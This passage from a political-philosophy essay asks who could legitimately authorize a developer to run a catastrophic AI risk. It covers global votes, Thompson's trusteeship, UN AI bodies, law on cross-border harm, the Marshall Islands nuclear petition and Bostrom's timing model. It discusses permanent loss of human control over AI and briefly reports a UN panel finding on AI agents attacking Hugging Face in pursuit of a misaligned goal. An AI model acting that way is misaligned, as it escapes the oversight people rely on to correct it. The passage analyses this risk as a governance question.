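Mathias Koenig-Archibugi replies that a large population doesn't seem to stop a country from becoming democratic, so global democracy may be unlikely but isn't impossible. Song answers that the statistics behind this argument use a very thin definition of democracy. One index rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, though Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Valentini (2014), in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy*, examines four versions of the claim that there can be no global democracy without a global people, and concludes that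 none defeats the ideal.

A single vote on catastrophic risk would need much less than Song has in mind, because it wouldn't require Norwegians and Nigerians to pay for each other's pensions or make laws together for decades. Even the permanent world assembly of about 6,500 representatives in a textbook case study from Oxford University Press (2019) would legislate on only a restricted set of issues. Song allows the all-affected principle to supplement state boundaries, but objects to making it the main way of drawing them.

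Her point about knowledge is harder to answer. Roughly two billion people don't use the internet, and hardly anyone has read a developer's safety tests. Enforcement is also a problem, because a no vote would mean little unless somebody could stop a company in California or Beijing. Song shares Kant's fear that a world state with that much power would become a tyranny. An agency that could stop only the largest AI training runs would be much less frightening, but the United States and China would still have to let its inspectors in.

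### Whether extinction affects everyone equally

People usually have different amounts at stake in a decision. Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, describes two ways of dealing with this, which are to give everyone affected an equal chance to take part or to make each person's influence proportional to her stake. He thinks proportional influence fits better if democracy is a method of adding up interests. Song points out that if an American trade decision threatened the basic interests of many Latin Americans and only minor interests of many Americans, proportional influence would give Latin Americans the greater say.

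Someone would have to measure the stakes, and people disagree about what their interests are. Karlsson Schaffer (2011) argues in *The boundaries of transnational democracy* that what counts as being affected is therefore itself a political question.

Most of these difficulties don't arise when the risk is extinction. Every plausible theory of interests includes staying alive, and each person has one life to lose. Every such decision endangers the same people, so Song's problem of constantly changing electorates disappears. Goodin's circle isn't a problem either, because the organizers can tell who should vote without knowing the result.

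The stakes are still not exactly equal. A ten-year-old would lose more years than an eighty-year-old, and the possible benefits vary even more. A company's founder could gain billions of dollars. A patient with a fatal disease might live if AI speeds up the search for a cure, so refusing the risk could be more likely to kill her than accepting it. If every benefit counted as a stake, the founder could claim extra votes in the world vote because he had so much money to gain, much as shareholders with more shares get more votes.

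The political theorist Ian Shapiro has a better version, in which people whose basic interests are most vitally affected have the strongest claims. The patient's and the farmer's lives are basic interests, but the founder's tenth billion dollars is not, so the patient and the farmer should have equal votes and the founder should get no extra votes.

Smaller catastrophes would harm people less evenly. An engineered pandemic would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce, and an attack on computer networks would do the most immediate harm in places that depend on them. The case for giving every person an equal vote is therefore strongest for extinction and a permanent loss of control.

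### Thompson's moral constituents

Thompson took up democracy beyond borders in *Democratic theory and global society* (1999), which Stock (2004) quotes and criticizes at length in *Searching for a Better World Order*. According to Stock, Thompson doesn't want a world electorate and expects little from stronger international institutions. Thompson thinks citizens have less control over these institutions than over national governments, and that adding layers of authority makes it harder to see who is responsible.

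One of Thompson's examples is a 1974 court case about Donato Casagrande, whose Italian family had moved to Munich. The city refused him an education grant because he was foreign, and the European Court of Justice ruled in his favor. Thompson was troubled that an international court could override a democratic state in this way. But Casagrande was a foreigner living under German rules, and he got his grant only because a court above the German state could hear his case.

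Thompson also doubts that global problems should be left to campaign groups and other voluntary organizations. If one group wants to develop a rain forest and another wants to preserve it, each can claim to speak for the people, and nothing settles which should prevail. He concludes that for the foreseeable future, states will probably exercise power more legitimately than other institutions.

But Thompson says officials must consider everyone their decisions bind, "whether de jure or de facto", including foreigners. He calls these people their "moral constituents". He suggests a state could set up forums where representatives speak for the ordinary citizens of other countries and answer the host state's arguments. It could even create "a kind of Tribune for non-citizens". As Stock quotes him, this tribune would only present claims and respond to counterclaims, whereas the tribunes of the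 common people in ancient Rome could veto other officials' acts.

Under this arrangement, Congress would have to listen to someone speaking for Bolivians before it let a developer endanger them. But the farmer might not qualify. Thompson leaves out people who are merely affected by a decision, because most foreigners don't take part in the "scheme of cooperation" that the state enforces. A foreign worker in Munich takes part in Germany's, but the farmer may have almost no dealings with the United States. Yet nobody can opt out of human extinction, so the words "de facto" suggest that the farmer would qualify.

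Thompson's examples were immigration, import restrictions and environmental agreements, so his definition doesn't settle whether the farmer should be included here. The limit presumably exists so that a state doesn't owe the whole world an explanation for everything it does. Very few decisions put the whole world in danger, so including the farmer in this one would add little to what states have to explain.

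Stock objects that Thompson's limit would exclude people in isolated countries such as Somalia and North Korea, who often need consideration most. He also doubts that a tribune would have more than token power. His best criticism is that Thompson compares states as they could be with international bodies as they are. This matters for AI because each government can say that if it refuses a dangerous project, another will go ahead. An agreement among the governments could address that excuse, but a tribune in Washington can't.

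### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly established two AI bodies in August 2025. One is the UN Scientific Panel on AI, which *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes as 40 independent experts from all regions. In September 2026 the panel published its first brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that people will stay in control.

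The panel could help a great deal with information, because governments that can't afford their own AI experts can now read the same assessment as rich ones. In its preliminary report in July, the panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may find they have waited too long, a concern that fits catastrophic risk well. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

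But the panel's job is to synthesize existing research, and it can't make a developer hand over its internal tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the preliminary report also defines AI without mentioning the people who develop it. If he is right, the definition is unhelpful here, because nobody can authorize or refuse a risk without knowing whose decision it is.

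By design, the experts don't represent anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has a plenary of all member states that approves its summaries for policymakers. Four of the 40 AI experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Independence from governments may make the panel's findings more credible, but it also leaves the farmer without even an indirect representative on it.

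Governments do take part in the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and few discussions of AI have included so many countries. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

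Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the Dialogue's mandate as discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. The Dialogue can't forbid a project, and its first meeting produced a summary by its two chairs. The recurring themes that CADE lists include unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children, but not catastrophic risk. For many delegations, getting access to AI at all may well be more urgent.

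Dryzek (2011) argues in *Global Democratization* that a collective decision is legitimate when the people it affects, or their representatives, take part in deliberation that influences it. Such a forum could meet this standard without holding elections. Accountability would then mean having to explain the decision. The Dialogue falls short because its discussions don't have to affect any decision. It would come closer if governments that host developers had to explain there, before a dangerous training run, why they were allowing it.

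The Security Council is the only UN body that could order a halt, since it can impose binding measures when it finds a threat to international peace. The panel has suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Council's responsibility. But the United States and China, which have the leading developers, are permanent members, so each could veto an order against its own companies.

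### International surveys and citizens' assemblies

An international survey can reach people whom diplomats don't speak for. A 2021 poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, covered about 125,000 people in 121 countries. Around 39% expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next twenty years, and 28% expected it mostly to harm them. The farmer had some chance of being interviewed, whereas a company board gives her no chance to be heard. But a poll gives people no power to refuse a risk, and its question was about help and harm in general. Someone who expects AI to improve her local clinic hasn't accepted a 1% chance of extinction, and people who live under repressive governments may be careful about what they tell an interviewer.

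Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn. Organizers choose members by lottery, let them question experts and ask them for recommendations. A Global Assembly on climate change did this in 2021 with 100 people from around the world. This is a good answer to Song's worry about knowledge, since informing 100 people properly is far easier than informing several billion.

The closest equivalents for AI have been narrower. In 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University researchers to bring together about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the subject and didn't ask participants whether it should build more powerful systems. Most countries, including nearly all the poorest, had no participants.

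Even a perfectly chosen world assembly would have a limited mandate. In an assembly of 100, each member would represent 82 million people who hadn't chosen her and couldn't remove her. The assembly's recommendation to refuse a risk would deserve a serious answer. Voters would find it useful advice if the assembly recommended accepting a risk, but a developer couldn't treat the members' approval as everyone's. An assembly would work best before a referendum, when it could examine the evidence and explain its findings to voters.

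### Agreements between governments

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. But most of the world's countries weren't there, and the declaration gave no one the power to stop a model. A year later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out one route to catastrophe if both countries keep their word, but it doesn't restrict AI developers.

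Later agreements have dealt mostly with other matters. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, member countries made commitments on child safety and discussed supply chains and sharing incident reports. Bolivia was neither a G7 member nor one of the other countries France involved, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists as India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

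States could go further and agree to an AI treaty modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their civilian reactors. The AI treaty could forbid training runs above a certain risk and provide for inspections of data centers. Countries without AI developers would still need a vote in the body that set the limit, or others would decide it for them.

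### The law on dangerous activities near a border

International law addresses more generally what a state owes people it endangers abroad. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. They apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm in other countries, and they expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. That closely fits catastrophic AI risk, except that the articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would presumably qualify, but lawyers could dispute at length whether harm from an AI system that spread through computer networks would.

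The articles set out a sequence of duties:

1. The state where the activity takes place must require prior authorization for it, based on an assessment of the risk.
2. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, that state must notify the countries likely to be affected, share the relevant information, and wait up to six months for their response before it decides.
3. If any of those countries asks, they must all consult each other and look for a solution that balances their interests fairly.
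4. The states concerned must also inform members of the public who are likely to be affected, and find out their views.

This is much more than developers now formally face in the United States or the European Union. If the United States applied the articles to a model that might kill everyone, the government would have to authorize the project and notify every other country. Bolivia would get information, six months to respond and a right to talks. The information might be incomplete, since a state may withhold data vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, and a developer's test results could easily qualify as both.

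Affected states don't get a veto. If the talks fail, the source state must take the other countries' interests into account, but it may still authorize the activity. The Commission kept that option open because otherwise any affected state could have blocked the project. Courts have taken a similar view of particular treaties. In 2010, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina properly about a pulp mill on their shared river. But it also held that Uruguay did not have to refrain from building once the negotiation period had ended.

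The articles aren't a treaty, and the General Assembly has only commended them to governments, though the basic duty to prevent serious cross-border harm is widely accepted as law. Their balance is sensible for a pulp mill, because if Argentina loses the argument, it can still monitor the river and sue for damages. Those remedies make the lack of a veto tolerable, and none of them would exist after human extinction.

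### If every government agreed

Suppose all 193 UN members signed a treaty that let a developer run a 1% risk of killing everyone. International law would generally treat each country as bound, however its government had come to power. But V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimates that roughly seven in ten people lived in autocracies in 2024. V-Dem counts countries such as India as autocracies even though several parties compete in their elections, so other counts are lower. By any of these counts, billions of people live under governments they can't vote out.

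In Thompson's terms, an elected president who signs the treaty has some authority from citizens to pass on, although, as with Congress, it matters what those citizens knew and voted for. A dictator controls his people but has no authority from them, so his signature makes him an author of the gamble without making them authors too. Stock suggests judging an international body by its procedures, by whether anyone was coerced into taking part, and by whether the outcome fairly represents the will of the relevant people. The treaty could have flawless procedures and still fail on representation. It might also fail on coercion if a poor country signed because it needed a loan.

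Unelected governments should not be excluded, because their people would then have no one to represent them in the decision. It would be better to count such a government's refusal but not its acceptance. A ruler who refuses keeps a danger away from his subjects, and he hardly needs a mandate for that. Even if his motives are bad, such as holding out for a bribe, his subjects are spared the risk. If he accepts, he gives up safety that belongs to his subjects, and he would need a mandate from them to do that.

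The treaty would therefore be a strong safeguard, because a reckless project would have trouble getting past 193 possible vetoes. But if one did, most of the people it endangered would still not have agreed to it, even through a representative, so the treaty would be a weak authorization. Governments could improve on this by holding a referendum in every country where a free vote was possible, but people in the other countries, whose consent was already missing, would still be left out.

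### If most of the world said yes

Suppose all of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults took part in a free and well-informed vote on whether to accept the 1% risk. If 60% accepted it, 2.3 billion people would have voted against it. On average, the gamble would kill about 23 million of those who voted against it, along with 24 million children who had no vote.

This is by far the strongest authorization considered so far. The voters are nearly all the adults in danger, they have seen the evidence, and they could have stopped the project. If the developer went ahead, no one could still accuse its head of usurping a public power, and 3.5 billion people would share responsibility for the decision, though those who voted no would still have grounds for complaint.

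A global vote would also bind the losing side less clearly than a national vote does. People who lose a national election usually accept the result partly because they belong to a continuing community in which they may win next time. Song thinks democracy needs this reciprocity, but if the gamble failed, there would never be another vote. The losers might also be concentrated in one place. India and China together have about 35% of the world's population, and Bolivia has roughly 0.15%. If nine in ten Bolivians voted no, they could reasonably say that other nations had held a vote about them and had never asked whether they accepted the arrangement.

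But if their refusal were final, 12 million people could decide for 8.2 billion, including patients who might die waiting for a cure. Taken further, the same reasoning would again give every individual a veto.

A higher threshold is a reasonable compromise. The Oxford University Press case study suggests that a world assembly might use supermajorities in selected cases, and few cases could deserve one more than this. The rule could require two-thirds of all voters and a majority in every region of the world. Such a rule favors refusal, but wrongly approving a project is the worse mistake because it could end in extinction, which no later vote could correct. If the world wrongly turns down a safe project, some patients will die who could have lived, but people can vote again the following year.

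A high threshold would also give the farmer, and others who now expect little from AI, some bargaining power for the first time. Developers who needed only a bare majority could concentrate on the countries that stood to gain most. If they needed support from every region, they would have to reduce the risk or promise these people a share of the benefits.

Some people would refuse whatever the offer. If nine in ten of the world's adults voted yes, about 580 million would still have voted no. Nobody could compensate them after a catastrophe, so anything they were owed would have to be provided before the project began. That might include a guaranteed share in the benefits, access to the test results, and another vote before anyone increased the risk.

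## Acting as trustee for people who cannot consent

If humans permanently lost control of AI, people born in 2100 would have to live with the result, but even a vote of every living adult today would leave them out. In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) argues that present citizens should act as trustees of democracy for such people. A trustee looks after something for somebody else, as a guardian manages money that a child will inherit.

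### Why democracies favor the present

Thompson calls democracy's bias toward living citizens "presentism", and he doesn't think it is all bad. Rulers who answer to living voters are less likely than revolutionaries or religious zealots to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant goal. But they tend to neglect slow environmental damage and to pass burdens on to children.

Thompson gives four reasons for the bias. People naturally care more about what will happen soon, and responsive governments act on that preference. One of the oldest arguments for democracy, which he quotes from John Stuart Mill, is that each person is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests, so representatives judge laws by how living voters expect to experience them. Politicians also hold office for only a few years and want results before they leave. Finally, older voters are numerous, so governments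 favor them through programs such as Social Security, which taxes young workers who can't expect a proportionate return.

Democracies usually deal with an excluded group by giving its members a vote or better representation. This can't help people who haven't been born, because they can't be citizens now. Some theorists would reserve seats in the legislature for representatives of the future, but Thompson points out that nobody could say how many seats there should be or who should elect the representatives. One proposal would give members of environmental groups a second vote for this purpose, which would violate the equality democracy depends on.

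Thompson also answers people who think the future needs no special protection. Later generations may be richer and know more, but that might not compensate them for irreversible damage, and political institutions are hard to repair once citizens lose confidence in them. A better objection is that nobody knows whether people in 2300 will want national parks or need renewable fuels. Thompson accepts this uncertainty as a reason not to plan for all their needs, but argues that it is also a reason to protect their ability to decide for themselves.

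### Why justice isn't enough

Living citizens who want to treat later ones justly will find many theories of justice hard to apply, because these theories derive justice from an agreement that people have made, or would make under fair conditions. Thompson argues that future citizens can't join even an imaginary agreement, because its terms would help determine who is born. A different energy policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two it produces a different population. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A woman born in 2200 into a world depleted by such a policy can't say that it made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed.

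The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they were or which generation they belonged to. Thompson takes up an objection from the political philosopher Brian Barry. The people Rawls imagined know that they can't change what earlier generations saved, so if they care only about themselves and their near descendants, they have little reason to save for later generations. Rawls revised the theory so that they had to choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Thompson thinks this version is better but already looks like trusteeship.

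Utilitarians avoid the problem of identity by comparing total welfare, regardless of who enjoys it. Thompson objects that citizens won't be much moved by a total that doesn't belong to anyone. Maximizing total welfare could also require ever larger populations with worse lives.

### Protecting later citizens' control

Thompson's own principle requires less foresight. Present citizens should try to ensure that later ones have "competent control over their collective decision making". At a minimum, they should leave their successors as much capacity for self-government as they have. Thompson bases this on John Locke's rule that a person may take land if "enough, and as good" remains for others. A more demanding version would give later citizens as much control as possible without living citizens losing any of their own. Under both versions, trustees protect the democratic process rather than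 all of later citizens' interests, so they needn't guess whether people will prefer presidents or parliaments.

Future citizens can't dismiss anyone who fails them. Thompson therefore suggests an independent office to speak for them, either a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. He models it on the Roman tribunes, as he did his tribune for non-citizens. The office could temporarily stop a government action that would seriously damage future self-government, subject to court review. It could also demand a "posterity impact statement" showing that the government's action was necessary to carry out the citizens' will and that no less restrictive alternative was available at reasonable cost. Thompson calls these ideas speculative.

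Thompson also thinks theorists separate foreign and future citizens too sharply. The Americans of 2200 may descend from people who now live in Bolivia, or the United States may no longer exist. Today's borders should therefore matter less the further into the future a decision's effects reach. Thompson expects the world will eventually need an international trustee.

His argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that officials must consider only those foreigners whom their decisions bind. If American trustees have to consider the Bolivian farmer's great-grandchildren, it would be odd for them to ignore the farmer. He doesn't conclude, though, that living foreigners should have a vote.

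### A risk that could end self-government

Thompson doesn't apply trusteeship to AI or human extinction, so its implications for them must be inferred. A permanent loss of human control would be one of the clearest possible breaches of trusteeship. Toxic waste leaves later citizens with worse options, but they can still decide together how to deal with it. People who lived under AI systems they couldn't correct or shut down would have no such choice, even if those systems kept them healthy and rich.

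Such a trustee apparently couldn't accept a chance of that outcome in return for cures or wealth, because Thompson's trustees have no authority to trade later citizens' self-government for those citizens' welfare. They might accept the risk to avoid a greater danger to self-government. So a developer could defend the risk to them by arguing that a dictatorship would otherwise build the same system with less care, but not by arguing only that AI will make people better off.

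Extinction is a harder case for the theory. Thompson assumes that there will be future citizens, and if nobody is born, nobody loses control of a government. On a strict reading, weakening a parliament would then violate the trustees' duty, but ending humanity would not. Thompson's text offers two ways around this. He counts people too young to be citizens among those whom democracy neglects, a group that includes the roughly 2.4 billion children alive today. He also writes that what needs representing is "something like the value of human flourishing in the future", not the claims of particular individuals. On that view, trustees can fail in their duty even if no identifiable future person has a claim against them.

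Thompson doesn't say how much risk a trustee may take. Some risk must be permissible, since every major policy carries some. A guardian may invest a child's inheritance and risk losing part of it, but may not stake all of it on one bet. Taking a risk of extinction is like making that bet, because everything could be lost.

Trustees also can't give a developer the authorization it lacks. People who don't exist yet haven't given anyone a mandate. Thompson's proposed office would delay, question and publicize decisions, but it would have no power to accept a danger on behalf of future citizens. Its members would be much like company directors with a duty to humanity, whose refusal carries more weight than their approval.

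### The Marshall Islands petition

The United States was once the trustee of people it endangered. In 1947 it agreed to govern the Marshall Islands and other Pacific islands under United Nations supervision. The UN classed the islands as a strategic area, but under Article 83 of the UN Charter, the basic aims of trusteeship, including progress toward self-government, still applied to their people.

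Fallout from the hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954 reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. On 20 April, eleven leaders who acted for the Marshallese Congress between its sessions, and 100 other islanders, complained to the UN. Their *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) described burns, nausea, hair loss and falling blood counts, and asked the United States to stop the tests immediately. If the tests had to continue for "the eventual well-being of all the people of this world" and no other site was available, the petitioners wanted evacuations, safety instruction, compensation and medical training. The US Mission to the UN forwarded the petition to Washington.

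Before the UN debate, the American delegate, Mason Sears, called the petition "both reasonable and helpful" (Sears, Midkiff and Heine, 1954). He said nobody could reasonably want the Soviet Union to be the only country testing nuclear weapons, so the question was whether the United States had taken enough care. Dwight Heine, who had helped write the petition, came to New York as a member of the American delegation. He had noticed that the city banned firecrackers, and said the hydrogen bomb was a "super-fire-cracker" that needed "super-safety rules".

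The UN Trusteeship Council, whose twelve members included the United States, voted on 15 July, and Gerig's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, a State Department memorandum, records the results. A Soviet proposal to end the tests lost by nine votes to one. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal, but the main paragraphs of its proposal lost seven to two. The United States voted for a resolution from Belgium, France and Britain, which passed nine to three.

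That resolution recommended precautions if the United States considered more tests necessary for world peace. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the British delegate said this was what "the petitioners themselves had asked". He correctly complained that the Soviet delegate had left out the islanders' alternative request, but he treated that request as if it settled the matter. A tenant who can't stop an eviction and asks for time to pack hasn't agreed to leave. The islanders had likewise asked for less harm if the tests continued, without waiving their complaint about them. They also hadn't said who should judge whether the tests were necessary for the whole world, and the Council left that judgment to the United States, which wanted to carry them out.

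The US government didn't want the Court to rule on whether the tests were legal. In the State Department's *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, officials maintained that they were, because the Charter required trust territories to play a part in keeping the peace. But the officials couldn't be sure of winning, and they didn't want to be seen defying even an advisory opinion.

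The United States accepted the recommendation on precautions, a British minister told Parliament that November (Hansard, 1954), and then announced another series of tests. *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (McCool, 1956), a US Atomic Energy Commission file, contains the islanders' second petition, dated 9 March 1956, in which they wrote that the United States had ignored their request to stop testing. They were fairly satisfied with the precautions and praised the care of the people evacuated from Rongelap, but the owners of Bikini and Enewetak had still received no compensation for their land.

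The file also contains a draft American reply. According to the draft, President Eisenhower had personally decided on the new tests after studies convinced him that there was no practicable alternative. It describes better weather forecasts, sea and air patrols, and radiation monitors on sixteen islands. It also quotes the islanders' phrase about the well-being of all the people of the world to explain why the tests had to continue. On 29 March the Council approved the tests, subject to precautions, over objections from India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria.

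The United States continued testing nuclear devices in the islands until 1958 and exploded 67 in total. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination. In 1979, a witness told the UN Trusteeship Council that, as far as he knew, nobody had carried out the international health survey that a Micronesian congressman had requested for the exposed islanders.

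Trusteeship did help the islanders somewhat. They could petition an international body, the Trusteeship Council, which debated their case in public and pressed the United States to take more care. But no independent body refused the United States permission. Thompson's design is better because his trustees would be independent of the government and a court would review their challenges. Even so, a majority of the Council could have asked for a court's opinion in 1954 and chose not to. Future generations would be in a weaker position than the islanders because they can't write a petition.

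The case also shows how easily officials can mistakenly treat a request for safety as consent. People who ask AI developers to test their models and to pay for any damage haven't agreed to the risk that remains.

### Bostrom's calculation

A developer might appeal to hypothetical consent, arguing that people would accept the risk if they were asked and understood what AI could do for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's work provides the best material for this argument, though he doesn't claim that anyone has consented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great advance in medicine everyone now alive will die too.

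His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year and gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI immediately kills everyone, building it now raises average life expectancy as long as

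(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting, which gives researchers time to make AI safer but means that more people die first. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. In the simplest version, his formula implies that developers should launch once the risk has fallen to

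(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research halves it every year. With Bostrom's figures, developers should wait about two and a half years and launch when the risk has fallen to 3.4%.

The result depends heavily on the death rate. The model converts a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or one person in 130, since most living people are not yet old. With that rate in the formula, the best wait in the same example is more than four years, and the risk at launch is about 1%.

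In Bostrom's more elaborate models, giving less weight to distant years generally favors a longer wait, as does people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. The prospect of a much better life favors a shorter wait. In many of these models, the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could then study the actual system. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. It also counts only people alive now, so of the people Thompson's trustees would speak for, it includes only today's children.

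### Why supposed consent isn't consent

Even if Bostrom's figures are right, they show at most what would benefit the average person. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help a conscious patient still has to ask her. Doctors may presume consent when a patient is unconscious and would die before anyone could ask, but most of the people at risk from AI can give or refuse consent, and there is time to ask them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to Rawls, arguing that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all.

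The patient also decides only about her own life, whereas Bostrom's operation would affect 8.2 billion people. He notes that his risk figure could stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. An operation that killed 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would leave average life expectancy about where it is now, but that would not mean the people who died had consented. Bostrom has since stressed that the simple calculation doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

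People also have different interests in the gamble. Bostrom accepts that old, ill or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people. Suppose again that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with eight years left would gain from the gamble if the risk were below 71%, but a ten-year-old with 70 years left would gain only if it were below 22%. At a risk of 50%, the gamble would be good for the 80-year-old and bad for the ten-year-old, so it would be false to say that "people" would accept it.

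We can't tell what someone would choose just by knowing her interests, either. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said that he wouldn't endorse his focus on existing people's ordinary interests all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although he is 58 and so, by Bostrom's arithmetic, should be keener on an early launch than most people.

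Hypothetical consent is more useful when the people affected cannot answer. Hyams (2022), in *Who should represent future generations in climate planning*, proposes choosing representatives who could command the "hypothetical acceptance" of future generations. This is a sensible way to choose trustees, although Thompson's doubts about imaginary agreements apply to it too. Trustees chosen this way would still have limits on what they may do, just as a guardian whom a child would probably have chosen can't gamble away the child's inheritance.

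### People who die while others wait

Nobody asks the people who would die during a delay for their consent, either. If superintelligence ended nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by sixteen months would lead to about 82 million deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 1% risk of extinction. A patient with a fatal disease could fairly complain that opponents of the gamble talk as if nobody were deciding whether she lives. If officials held back a working vaccine, few people would excuse them on the grounds that the virus caused the deaths.

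This is a serious argument, but the comparison is generous to AI. New treatments usually need years of trials, and they take longer to reach poor countries. Less dangerous AI systems might also find some of the cures, and Bostrom accepts that such a medical breakthrough would justify a longer wait. The figure of 82 million leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

The patient and the farmer also have different kinds of complaint. The patient wants help against a disease the developer didn't cause, while the farmer objects to a danger the developer would create. Someone with a strong claim to help doesn't usually have a right to help that might kill everyone else. The patient can accept the danger for herself, but she can't waive the farmer's complaint. Not having asked either of them gives the developer a reason to ask both, but no right to choose between them.

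### Whether refraining needs authorization

Thompson's demand for consent applies to officials who do wrong in the citizens' name, so a developer that declines to build a dangerous system doesn't seem to need authorization. A government that forbids everyone to build such a system does need authorization, because it uses force on its citizens' behalf. A law passed by an elected legislature after open debate would normally be enough. But Thompson also holds officials responsible for harm they could have prevented, so legislators who voted for a ban would share responsibility for foreseeable deaths that AI would have averted. He doesn't discuss such a case, but a justified ban might be a case of dirty hands if it wronged the patients who died waiting. The public would then owe those patients something, such as more money for medical research or an exemption for AI systems that only help to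 design drugs.

Trusteeship wouldn't justify waiting forever. Thompson considers it a virtue of democracy that it doesn't sacrifice living people for a distant goal, and he would let his trustees stop a decision only temporarily. Some of the dangers Bostrom sees in a pause would also threaten self-government. Exempting the military from a pause could concentrate power, and enforcing a global ban might require controls that push countries toward totalitarian rule. Bostrom also worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent. A trustee would have to weigh these dangers against the dangers of going ahead.

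Legislators could reduce the last danger by passing a ban that expired unless they renewed it. Later citizens could repeal a mistaken ban, though they couldn't bring back patients who had died while it was in force. After a permanent loss of control, they would have no way to correct the decision to go ahead.
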